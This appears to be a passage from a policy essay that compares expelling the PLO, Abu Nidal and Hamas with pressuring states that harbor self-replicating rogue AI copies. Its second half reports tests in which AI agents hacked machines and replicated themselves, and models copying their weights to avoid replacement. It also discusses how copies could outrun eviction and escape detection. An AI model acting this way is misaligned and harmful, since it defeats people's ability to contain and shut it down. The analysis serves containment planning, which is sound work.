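The second move came after Israel invaded Lebanon on 6 June 1982, besieged Beirut and demanded that the PLO leave. The Lebanese government had little control over armed groups in its own capital. The American envoy Philip Habib negotiated the terms, and about 14,000 people left the city between 21 August and 1 September. Most were Palestinian fighters, and the rest were mainly Syrian soldiers. The fighters dispersed to eight Arab countries, including Sudan, and Arafat moved his headquarters to Tunis, more than 2,000 kilometres from Israel. Two weeks after the evacuation ended, Lebanese Christian militiamen entered the Beirut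 camps of Sabra and Shatila and killed between several hundred and about 3,500 people, most of them civilians whom the evacuated fighters could no longer defend.

After 1982 the PLO could no longer shell northern Israel or send large raiding parties across the border. Many of its fighters had remained in eastern and northern Lebanon, but Syria backed a mutiny among them and forced Arafat out of Tripoli, his last Lebanese stronghold, in December 1983. Attacks continued. In September 1985 gunmen linked to Fatah killed three Israelis on a yacht in Cyprus, and Israel answered by bombing the PLO's headquarters near Tunis. A week later a smaller PLO faction hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* and killed an American passenger. But these were isolated operations, and in December 1988 Arafat publicly renounced terrorism.

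Distance from Israel probably helped push the PLO towards diplomacy, but some of its leaders had considered a compromise since the mid-1970s. The Palestinian uprising that began in December 1987 also gave Arafat a reason to negotiate before local leaders could displace him. A count of PLO attacks overstates how much safer Israel became. A ceasefire on the Lebanese border had largely held for almost a year before the invasion, and the occupation that followed helped create Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese movement that fought Israel for decades. On the total-harm test, that violence counts against the gain from removing the PLO.

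### Abu Nidal in Iraq, Syria and Libya

Sabri al-Banna, known as Abu Nidal, was Fatah's representative in Baghdad until he broke with Arafat in 1974. With Iraqi support he built an organization of a few hundred members that killed Israelis, Jews abroad, Arab diplomats and PLO moderates. In June 1982, while the group was under Iraq's protection, its gunmen shot Israel's ambassador in London. The Israeli government used the shooting as its pretext for invading Lebanon, and the war drove the PLO, Abu Nidal's rival, out of its haven there.

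Saddam Hussein expelled Abu Nidal in November 1983. Iraq was losing ground in its war with Iran and wanted help from the United States, which objected to Iraq's support for terrorist groups. Abu Nidal moved to Syria, whose government found him useful. His gunmen attacked Jordanian diplomats in several countries while Syria and Jordan were at odds. Harnisch and Kirchner, who compare Syria's alliances with Abu Nidal, Hamas and the Kurdish PKK, conclude that domestic and foreign threats led the regime to work with such groups when openly confronting its neighbours was too risky.

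His organization then became more dangerous than it had been in Iraq. In November 1985 it hijacked an EgyptAir flight that landed in Malta, where about 60 people died, most of them during a rescue attempt. A month later its gunmen killed 19 people at the Rome and Vienna airports, and in September 1986 they attacked an American airliner in Karachi and a synagogue in Istanbul. Libya seems to have helped with some of these attacks, so Abu Nidal had his next host before Syria expelled him.

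Syria closed Abu Nidal's offices in June 1987. Britain had broken off relations with Syria the previous October, after a London court convicted a man of trying to put a bomb on an Israeli airliner and the British government found that Syrian officials had helped him. The United States withdrew its ambassador, and most of Britain's European partners adopted limited sanctions. They wanted Syria to stop supporting terrorism, and Washington sent its ambassador back soon after the offices closed.

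Abu Nidal went to Libya, and many of his fighters gathered in Lebanon. The group still killed people in Khartoum and on a Greek ferry in 1988, and in 1991 it assassinated one of Arafat's closest deputies in Tunis. It did little after that. Libya stopped hosting Abu Nidal in the late 1990s. He died of gunshot wounds in Baghdad in August 2002, and Iraq called his death a suicide.

McLean and colleagues write that Iraq, Syria and Libya each expelled Abu Nidal to gain relief from international sanctions. They cite no source for this, and the explanation fits Syria better than Iraq or Libya. Washington had taken Iraq off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1982, the year before Iraq expelled him, so Iraq was seeking help more than relief. The Security Council suspended its sanctions on Libya in April 1999 because Libya had surrendered two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing. The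 surrender met the Council's most specific demand, which Abu Nidal's departure did not.

The moves also don't explain Abu Nidal's decline well. Former members said that in the late 1980s he had hundreds of his own people killed as suspected traitors, which would have ruined a group of that size in any country.

### Hamas's leaders from Amman to Doha

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, had its armed wing in Gaza and the West Bank but ran its political bureau from Amman. The United States, Israel and the Palestinian Authority all wanted Jordan to curb it. In August 1999 Jordan closed the bureau's offices. The authorities wanted Khaled Meshaal, the bureau's head, and three colleagues to give up their work for Hamas or leave, and in November they put the four men on a plane to Qatar. All four were Jordanian citizens, and the constitution forbids the government to deport citizens, so officials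 claimed the men had agreed to go.

Hamas had carried out few large attacks in the two years before the expulsion, partly because the Palestinian Authority had arrested many of its members. After a new uprising began in September 2000, Hamas killed hundreds of Israelis, most of them in suicide bombings. The expulsion from Jordan did not cause the uprising, and it did little to prevent the bombings because the armed wing that carried them out was based in Gaza and the West Bank.

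Meshaal soon settled in Damascus, which was closer to the Palestinian territories and had a government hostile to Israel. He returned to Doha in 2012 because he would not support Bashar al-Assad in Syria's civil war. Qatar says it opened Hamas's office there at Washington's request, to keep a channel to the group. On 7 October 2023 Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. In November 2024 American officials said they had told Qatar that Hamas was no longer welcome, but Qatar did not publicly expel the group. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha, killing five members of the group and a Qatari security officer but missing the senior leaders.

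Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire a month later, and Hamas's position in Qatar worsened the following summer. The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas moves covert operations to Turkey after Qatari restrictions* relays a report from the Israeli broadcaster KAN on 5 August 2026. Qatar had wanted Meshaal to lead the political bureau, but on 20 July Hamas chose Khalil al-Hayya, who is closer to Iran. According to KAN, Qatar then required Hamas's leaders to get permission for official meetings, and Hamas began moving most of its covert work, including its planning and cyber departments, to Turkey. The leadership and its public activities were to stay in Doha.

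The Saudi newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat had already reported in July that Hamas was shifting its main operations to Turkey. In retelling the story, The Yeshiva World's *TERROR SHIFT* places the leadership vote in Ankara, while the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat (2026) places it in Istanbul. The scale of the shift is uncertain, since both retellings rely on unnamed Palestinian sources. Contacts with the Turkish state are better documented. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish intel chief meets Hamas delegation* reports that Turkey's intelligence chief met al-Hayya's delegation in Istanbul in November.

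If KAN is right, Qatar's restrictions displaced only part of Hamas. Outsiders can still find and talk to the political leaders in Doha, but the departments they would most want to watch have moved to Turkey, which places fewer demands on them. Neither host seems likely to hand anyone over. Davar's *Qatar and Turkey Signed a Mutual Defence Agreement* (2026) reports that the two countries signed the agreement on 13 November. It may make another Israeli strike on Hamas's leaders in either country riskier for Israel.

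The war in Gaza has weakened Hamas far more than any of these moves. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *The gun or the olive branch* reports that the group has lost nearly all its heavy weapons and about a quarter of its tunnels. It also cites an Israeli estimate that some 9,000 of about 35,000 fighters from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have died. That would leave roughly three-quarters of them, not counting new recruits, but Israel has also killed most of the armed wing's senior commanders.

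On 30 July 2026 Hamas and other factions in Gaza accepted a roadmap for handing over power and disarming in phases. By mid-November the parties had still not agreed how to carry it out, according to Fakti.bg's *Hamas criticizes delay to transitional administration in Gaza*. Mousa Abu Marzouk, a senior official whom Jordan had also expelled in 1999, said at the end of November that Hamas's rockets "have run out". News' *Senior Hamas official says withdrawal from Gaza ceasefire deal remains an option* (2026) reports that he also said leaving the ceasefire remained an option. Hamas was under pressure to give up its arsenal, so he had reason to play it down.

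### What differed between the new havens

| Move | New host's control of its territory | Its wish to restrain the guest | Distance from targets and supporters | Did fighters move too? | Activity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLO to Lebanon, 1970–71 | Weak | Divided, and bound by the 1969 agreement | On Israel's border, among Palestinian refugees | Yes, most survivors | More attacks abroad, then raids from Lebanon |
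| PLO to Tunis, 1982 | Firm | Considerable | Far from both | Some, the rest scattered | Far fewer raids, a turn to diplomacy |
| Abu Nidal to Syria, 1983 | Firm | Slight, until 1986 | Near some targets, but the group also struck across Europe | Yes, in small numbers | Its deadliest attacks |
| Abu Nidal to Libya, 1987 | Firm | Slight at first, growing in the 1990s | Farther away | Partly, many went to Lebanon | Decline after 1988 |
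| Hamas leaders to Qatar, 1999, then Syria | Firm | Some in Qatar, little in Syria | Far, then near | No, they were already in Gaza and the West Bank | Many more attacks from 2000, for other reasons |

Control of territory alone is a poor predictor of how well a host shelters an armed group. Syria and Lebanon were both good havens, although Syria could have stopped Abu Nidal but did not want to, while Lebanon could not stop the PLO. *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens* (Arsenault and Bacon 2014) likewise sorts havens into types instead of assuming that groups find sanctuary only in weak states and "ungoverned spaces". *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman 2005) argues that a state's tolerance, for example of fundraising or cross-border traffic, is often as important to a group as deliberate aid. Tunisia differed from both Syria and Lebanon because it could restrain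 the PLO and had good reason to.

Distance mattered when a group relied on raids or artillery, and the PLO could use neither from Tunis. It mattered much less to Abu Nidal, whose gunmen travelled by air in small teams, or to al-Qaeda, which attacked two African cities while based in Afghanistan. A government can therefore gain more by forcing a cross-border army far from the border than by moving a small network that works through foreign cells.

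Separating leaders from fighters had opposite effects on the PLO and Hamas. In 1982 the PLO's leaders and the men around them all lost access to the border, and without an army the leaders became more willing to negotiate. In 1999 only Hamas's leaders moved. Its fighters stayed close to their targets and could operate without daily orders from Amman. Where the fighters were seems to explain more of the later violence than where the political office was.

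The outcome of an expulsion also depends on whether the expelled actor finds a new haven, as every one in the table did. In October 1998 Syria, facing a Turkish threat of war, expelled Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the PKK, which had fought Turkey since 1984. He tried several countries, but none would keep him, and Turkish agents seized him in Nairobi four months later. The PKK declared a ceasefire and did not resume its campaign until 2004. Expulsion led to custody because Turkey and its allies also pressed the countries where he sought refuge. Nobody put similar pressure on bin Laden's possible hosts, though Washington did tell Sudan not to send him to Somalia.

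### Statistical studies of sanctuary

Carter (2012), in *A blessing or a curse?*, collected new data on state sponsors and distinguished a group's forcible destruction by its target from its internal collapse. A sponsor's resources helped a group hold together, but a group whose sponsor also gave it a safe haven was more likely to be destroyed by force. Carter suggests that such sponsors have a motive to inform on their guests because they want to avoid military operations on their own soil.

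This finding casts doubt on the assumption that state support always makes a group safer. Sudan showed some of the behaviour Carter describes when it let France take Carlos the Jackal. But the study compares groups with different kinds of support, so it does not directly show what happens when one group moves. Informing by hosts is also only one possible explanation for the pattern. Another is that target states may try harder to destroy groups that have a foreign haven.

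McLean and colleagues tested whether sanctioning states helped to end the groups based there. From an initial 648 groups, they studied the 209 that operated across borders between 1922 and 2006. Of these, 150 ended, but only 35 through police or military action. They counted only endings by force in their Weibull survival model, which estimates how a group's yearly risk of ending changes with its age and circumstances.

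According to the published coefficients, converted here into ratios, an embargo on the home base multiplied the yearly risk of a forced end by about 2.9, sanctions with high economic costs by about 3.0, and import restrictions by about 3.5. These estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent range for embargoes runs from almost no effect to a nearly eightfold increase, and the range for import restrictions just includes no effect. The estimate for blockades, a reduction in risk almost to zero, is weak evidence of their effect, because a figure that extreme usually means that the data contain no forced endings under a blockade.

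Sanctions on countries that were fighting the groups had the opposite effect. Export restrictions on such a country cut the risk of a forced end to about a sixth of what it was without them. But the distinction is hard to apply when a government is divided. In Lebanon in the 1970s, parts of the government opposed the PLO while others tolerated it. Sanctions on a host like that might weaken the people who want to expel the group.

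The study does not measure displacement either. A group that loses one base and continues from another counts as surviving, so the study does not record its expulsion as an ending. The sanctions it counts include some that governments imposed for reasons unrelated to terrorism. For groups with several home bases, the researchers used only the poorest, which is a rough way to treat an organization like Abu Nidal's.

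In *Do Failed or Weak States Favor Resident Terrorist Groups' Survival?*, Gaibulloev, Piazza and Sandler (2024) found that groups survive longer in failing states. Groups become more likely to end as the government controls more of its territory, but only up to a threshold. The researchers summarize this and a companion study of more than 600 groups between 1970 and 2016 in Just Security's *Terrorism and the Threat of Weak States*. For each additional 1 per cent of territory that a government lost, resident groups lasted about 1.7 per cent longer.

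The companion study, *Are Resident Terrorist Groups Productive in Weak States?* (2025), found that groups in weak states also carry out more attacks at home and abroad. The result held for four measures of weakness, including lost territory and poor tax collection. The number of attacks is closer to the total-harm test than survival is, because a group can last for decades while doing little harm.

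These findings are compatible with Carter's. A government that controls its territory can find the groups it harbors and hand them over in exchange for something, while a failing government often cannot. Together the studies suggest that a move from a functioning state to a failing one is the worst outcome for everyone except the group. The PLO's move to Lebanon and bin Laden's to Afghanistan fit this pattern, but Abu Nidal's years in Syria show that a strong state can be just as useful to a group as long as it wants the violence.

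### Which groups hosts expel

Hosts do not choose at random whom to expel. If they mostly expel groups that are already failing, comparing expelled groups with others will make expulsion look more effective than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 groups are in decline. Three-quarters of those will end within five years whether or not they are expelled, as will a quarter of the other 60. If hosts expel 20 of the declining groups and 12 of the others, 56 per cent of the expelled groups will end in that time, against 40 per cent of those that stay, even though expulsion has no effect.

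Bin Laden fits this pattern, since he was short of money and losing followers before Sudan acted. King Hussein, by contrast, attacked the PLO in 1970 because it had become strong enough to threaten his throne, and its later recovery may reflect that strength more than anything Lebanon offered. Syria expelled Abu Nidal after an unusually violent period, so his attacks might well have become less frequent even without the expulsion.

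In *Turning off the taps*, Karlén (2019) used survival analysis to study state support for rebel movements between 1975 and 2009 and found that only some of the factors that lead a state to start supporting a group also explain why it stops. Accounting for the reasons a host took a group in is therefore not enough to correct for selection.

Gaibulloev and his colleagues faced a similar problem, because long-lived groups may weaken states as well as benefit from weak ones. They tried to solve it by using natural disasters, combined with a country's ethnic divisions, as a source of state failure that the groups had not caused. This method works only if disasters affect the groups solely by weakening the state, which is doubtful because an earthquake can also destroy a group's camps or bring it recruits and relief money. No comparable source of chance variation exists for expulsions, and the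 few well-known cases tend to involve groups that survived long enough for people to write about them.

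## What pressure on a host state would achieve against rogue AI

Bin Laden could live in only one country at a time and left his land and companies behind when he left Khartoum, but an AI system is a set of files that can be copied and run in several countries at once. A rogue AI population consists of copies of an AI system that run, obtain resources and replicate outside any human's control. A country harbors these copies only if its government knows they are running there, on rented or hijacked machines, and lets them stay.

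No state is publicly known to harbor a rogue AI population, and no such population is publicly known to have sustained itself outside human control. The evidence so far concerns whether AI systems have the skills to form one.

### Evidence on self-replication

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The agent has to copy its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its program code, and the software it runs on. It also needs a machine to copy them to, and usually money to pay for that machine.

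The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It scored models on 11 simplified tasks, covering skills such as buying computing power or passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

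Completing the whole sequence is much harder than completing separate tasks. A system with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there, which matters most for a lasting population. The UK AI Security Institute judged that they were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would also have to avoid detection. In the Institute's earlier test of seven models, none could perform every component.

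The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment published in February 2026, reached a similar conclusion. It found that AI systems had shown the ability to keep operating despite attempts to shut them down only in certain laboratory settings, and that they could not reliably pass the identity checks that control access to cloud computing. Both findings may be out of date because they cover older models than those now in use.

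Newer results from Palisade Research, a group that studies how people might lose control of AI, are more worrying. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could break into another machine and set up a working copy there. The best freely downloadable model succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. Among one company's proprietary models, the success rate rose from 6 per cent for a model released in May 2025 to 81 per cent for one released the following February. Those proprietary models had no access to their own files, so they installed a different, freely available model instead. In a separate demonstration, each new copy made the next, spreading through machines in four countries in under three hours.

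The researchers had told the agents to do this, and had given each target machine one easy flaw and no defences. A well-run company's servers would be much harder to enter. The results show that a model can complete the sequence under favourable conditions, which earlier tests of separate skills could not show. The experiment did not test how a copy would survive once somebody tried to remove it.

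There is less evidence that models replicate without instructions. The UK Institute found no spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure, and another in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. These findings are compatible with the Institute's, since both studies gave models a reason to replicate. But a rogue population could start without a model deciding to escape, if a criminal released a self-copying agent on purpose and then lost control of it.

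### How copies differ from people

Copying an AI system leaves the original in place. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest freely available models at about one terabyte. Sending that much data takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. The Security Council gave Sudan at least two weeks' notice of its measures. With that much warning, a population of rogue AIs could copy itself abroad before the host evicted any of it, and all of it could survive (a surviving fraction of 1).

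However, a stored file is harmless until somebody or something runs it. All the weights may survive an eviction while most of the running copies stop for lack of machines. Estimates of the surviving fraction should therefore count running copies and treat the stored files, which are very hard to destroy, as a means of regrowth.

Surrender also achieves less when the harbored actor is software. Sudan could not have handed over bin Laden and still had him, but a host can give foreign inspectors one copy of an AI system to study and keep another. Outsiders can't confirm a departure as they could in 1996, either. Bin Laden's interviews in Afghanistan showed that he no longer lived in Khartoum, but finding a copy of an AI system in one country doesn't show whether another country still has one.

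A host may find the copies profitable, as Sudan found bin Laden while his money lasted. AI copies could write software, do research or break into foreign networks, and the host would need only more chips and electricity to get more of this work. Barnett argues that there are strong incentives to develop a highly capable model despite the risks. The same incentives would lead a government to keep one that had arrived by itself. A host that really removed the copies would lose their work, but it would lose almost nothing by faking an eviction and keeping a hidden copy.

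The host would also have reasons for caution. By definition, it would not control the AI population, so it would receive services only as long as the copies kept providing them. Sudan could threaten bin Laden's companies and eventually seized them, but a government that let copies spread through its ministries and power stations might become unable to remove them. It would probably be easier to persuade before that happened.

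A host state could help copies of a rogue AI much as Sudan helped al-Qaeda by giving it passports. Identity checks have been one of the main obstacles in the replication tests, and a government could issue valid company registrations or provide the machines itself. Tests of unaided models may therefore underestimate what a harbored population could do.

Copies of a rogue AI need chips, power and a way to pay for both. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett, which limits where large numbers of them could run. A few copies could run in more places, because running a frontier model takes only a few chips, even though training it may take 10,000 or 100,000. One of the smaller models in the Palisade tests ran on a single data-centre chip. A country with no AI industry could shelter a few copies of a large model or many copies of a weak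 one, but not tens of thousands of copies of the best.

Writing at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that economic sanctions, legal liability and even force may lose their effect on an AI system that can replicate and secure its own computing power or energy. Such a system might not weigh threats as a government does. This is a good reason to put pressure on the host, which has trade, territory and officials who want to travel. The pressure will work only if the host is still able to comply.

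### The delay in days

The recovery model puts the delay from a forced move at D × log2(1/f), where D is the doubling time and f the surviving fraction. Suppose that a rogue population doubles every 60 days and that 10 per cent of its running copies survive. Then

delay = 60 × log2(10) ≈ 60 × 3.32 ≈ 199 days.

If the copies leave before the host acts and find machines to run on, f is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so there is no delay.

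These inputs are invented, and the doubling time matters as much as the surviving fraction. In the Palisade demonstration, each copy took less than an hour to produce the next, so copying speed is unlikely to limit growth. Growth would depend on how quickly the copies could find poorly defended machines or earn money to rent them, which nobody knows.

| Running copies that survive worldwide | Delay if the population doubles every 60 days | Delay if it doubles every 7 days |
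|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None | None |
| 80 per cent | 19 days | 2 days |
| 50 per cent | 60 days | 7 days |
| 10 per cent | 199 days | 23 days |
| 1 per cent | 399 days | 47 days |

The surviving fraction has to count copies in every country. If copies are spread evenly over five countries and their number doubles every 60 days, one host that destroys all the copies on its territory leaves 80 per cent and delays growth by 19 days. If four of the five hosts do so on the same day, 20 per cent survive and the delay is 139 days. Acting in turn is far less effective. If the hosts act one at a time, 60 days apart, and each destroys a fifth of the total, the population still grows by 60 per cent between one action and the next.

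Pressure can also slow the population's growth, even if every copy survives. Suppose eviction forces the copies onto scarcer hardware and the doubling time rises from 60 days to 90. After 180 days the population would be four times its original size instead of eight. It would reach eight times its original size after 270 days, a delay of 90 days, and each later doubling would add another 30 days to the delay.

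Real growth could not continue at a constant rate either, because the chips would run out. If each copy needs eight chips, and the copies can use 40,000 chips in the host state and 8,000 elsewhere, then 5,000 copies can run in the host's data centres and 1,000 outside. If the host shuts them out, no more than 1,000 can run until they find new machines, however many files they have stored. Bin Laden faced no comparable limit in Afghanistan, which had more camps for him than Sudan did.

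Reducing the population might even stop its growth, if growth requires a minimum size. *Ecology of AI Agents: Collaboration Creates a Population Threshold for Takeoff* (2026) cites biological research on Allee effects, in which individuals do worse when there are too few of them. If a population of 4,000 needed 500 cooperating copies to keep growing, removing 90 per cent would leave 400, and the survivors might dwindle. But this applies only if the copies need one another. If a single copy can find a machine and install the next by itself, as in the Palisade demonstration, the threshold may be one.

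### What responders propose

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into two steps. Containment cuts an AI system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. Neutralization then removes the system before the authorities restore normal service. He warns that restoring service first would bring back nearly the original threat, because dormant copies on ordinary devices could restart. The authorities could be almost certain of success only if they replaced the affected hardware or left it disconnected indefinitely, and he thinks they are unlikely to do so.

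His scale of containment measures has three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters and parts of the network, with several countries acting together. Class 2 shuts down power and industrial production, which he expects would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He would use it only if humanity were about to lose control permanently.

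One of his scenarios, a "swarm" of moderately capable copies on cloud servers and household devices, closely resembles a rogue AI population. The copies would be hard to eradicate because they would be everywhere and would keep replicating. Judged by his two steps, evicting them from one country is partial containment at best, because it takes away that country's machines without neutralizing any of the copies.

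Gruetzemacher leaves the geopolitics aside, although he notes that an AI system established around the world would require either coordination between states or violations of their sovereignty. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He assumes an AI system that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. He considers three options:

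- Nuclear detonations in space could damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 of them. Buildings would protect much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
- Shutting down the internet would require control over organizations in many countries. It might slow the spread of the AI but would not remove it, and people would then have to organize the removal without the internet.
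- Other AI programs could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thinks this is somewhat more promising, but it is speculative, and programs strong enough to win might themselves escape control.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He adds that if the authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres might be better than a pulse. This is the best argument in his study for pressuring a host, because a cooperative government can switch off a building that outsiders could reach only by sabotage or attack.

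Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's study before publication and builds on his work, so the two papers are not fully independent. Both concentrate on extreme cases. A government facing a few hundred copies of a rogue AI in one foreign data centre would have gentler options than the ones the papers mainly discuss.

Other researchers have worked on preparing governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to Gruetzemacher, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework that stresses readiness within organizations and coordination between them. Generous and colleagues want dedicated response teams and resources in place before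 an incident. They also want detection methods kept more secret, because developers now train AI models on published discussions of how to catch them.

Most of this is still advice. Gruetzemacher wants governments to negotiate in advance how they would shut systems down in several jurisdictions at once. Barnett's plan for restraining AI development relies on an international agreement that researchers have proposed. No known treaty obliges a state to shut down or delete a rogue AI population on its territory, or to help other states trace one. Governments can agree to warn each other about AI incidents without accepting either duty.

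Sudan at least had an extradition treaty with Ethiopia, but the Security Council spent months arguing over what Sudan had to do if the suspects had already left. If rogue AI copies doubled every 60 days, a similar argument lasting six months would give them time to grow about eightfold. The Council could impose duties on a host under Chapter VII, as it did with Sudan, but a permanent member could veto any imposed on itself, and two permanent members, the United States and China, are leading AI powers.

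### Whether displacing copies is worth anything

One argument against counting displacement as success is that some copies would survive it. If copies can leave in hours and pressure takes weeks, they will have moved before the host acts. Air and colleagues point out that acting at a single point cannot contain an agent that spreads by itself, because every copy has to be disabled. Eviction could make this harder by scattering copies from one known place across a dozen countries. The authorities would then have more hosts to persuade, and some of those hosts might not know what was running on their territory.

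A government also cannot be sure that the host has kept its word. Barnett argues that once other states know a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. He rates the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse. His institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, and the difficulty of removing them later supports that policy. But his reasoning does not depend on the policy, because a one-terabyte file fits on an ordinary hard drive and inspectors cannot search every drive in a country.

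Displacement can weaken a rogue AI by depriving it of hardware. If a host's large data centres hold most of the running copies and no other state will offer comparable room, eviction reduces the number that can run at once and slows their growth. The copies may have to rent machines, which exposes them to identity checks and leaves payment records, or take over other people's machines, whose owners can notice the lost performance and remove them. Fewer copies have less capacity to earn money or carry out attacks, and defenders gain time to repair weaknesses.

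Copies pushed onto scarcer hardware are not always easier to find, though. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is difficult to hide, so copies may be easier to find there than anywhere else. Copies that leave it for smuggled chips or household computers would probably grow more slowly, but investigators could also lose track of them. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may not appear in the financial and supply records that would otherwise reveal them. The CIA officer was right that bin Laden would be easier to watch in Afghanistan, but that doesn't show that displaced copies would be easier to watch too.

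A rogue AI population has few places to go if the model is so large that each copy needs several advanced chips, and closing one large haven could hold it back for months. It has many more options if each copy can run on one chip, and efficiency improvements may make that possible for more capable models. Displacement could therefore work against the largest models for a while, but become less useful as the hardware they need gets cheaper or more common.

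The value of a delay also depends on how responders use it. The spammers who lost McColo and the operators of Lumma rebuilt because the action left them the means to do so. If responders do nothing more during a 199-day delay, the same population of rogue AIs will still be there when it ends, perhaps on machines that are harder to find. In that time, responders might be able to trace the survivors, tighten checks on cloud accounts and persuade a second host state to cooperate.

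Eviction alone looks nearly worthless against copies of a rogue AI, and it could easily do harm by warning them and spreading them. Denying them hardware is worth much more, provided that several large host states act together before the copies have somewhere else to run.

### What to demand of a host

The United States asked Sudan for bin Laden's departure and got exactly that. With software, the wording of the demand would matter even more.

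| Demand | What the host would have to do | Whether outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Make the copies leave its machines and networks | Hardly, since it could keep a copy |
| Shutdown | Stop the machines that run the copies | At sites the inspectors know about |
| Deletion | Erase every stored copy | Probably not |
| Help in tracing copies | Supply records of transfers, payments and machines, and let investigators examine them | Partly, by finding the copies that the records point to |

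Anyone who thinks displacing a rogue AI is worthless should demand deletion, so that the host state keeps nothing, and help with tracing, because copies elsewhere remain a threat, rather than ask the host to expel the AI. Deletion is worth demanding even though nobody can fully verify it, because the demand makes keeping a copy a clear breach, and a single discovered file or defector would then prove bad faith. Relief for the host should not depend mainly on a promise of deletion, since a dishonest government could make that promise as easily as an honest one.

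Someone who thinks displacement buys time should demand shutdown, with exit as a last resort. Shutdown stops the copies running on the host's machines without sending them to another haven, and it is easier to verify than deletion. Barnett describes an extreme version in which states disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power is off. The host would lose all the other work those chips do, so governments would probably disconnect only the chips in particular buildings, for limited periods. Exit might still be worth having if the host refused everything else and the copies could move only to a few closely watched machines.

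Both views support demanding that the host trace the AI's copies. Britain took a similar position in 1996, when it told the Security Council that Sudan's duty continued even if the suspects had left. A host's records might show when the copies arrived, what they paid for, and where they sent their files. Investigators could also compare the copies on different machines to learn how they spread. The same records might incriminate the host's own officials, as Sudan found when it produced a suspect's boarding pass. Outside governments could reduce that problem by promising in advance not to base new penalties on honest disclosures.

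Tracing may conflict with shutdown, because running copies can lead investigators to others. Suppose immediate shutdown would destroy 80 per cent of the copies, and ten days of surveillance beforehand would raise that to 90 per cent. Waiting would halve the number of survivors, which would delay the population's recovery by one doubling time. If the population doubles every 60 days, that delay is much longer than the ten-day wait. If it doubles every week, the delay is only seven days, so the host should act at once.

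The calculation assumes that the copies don't learn of the surveillance. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed disappeared from Qatar in 1996 while he was being watched, and a copy with a fast connection would need only a few hours' warning to leave.
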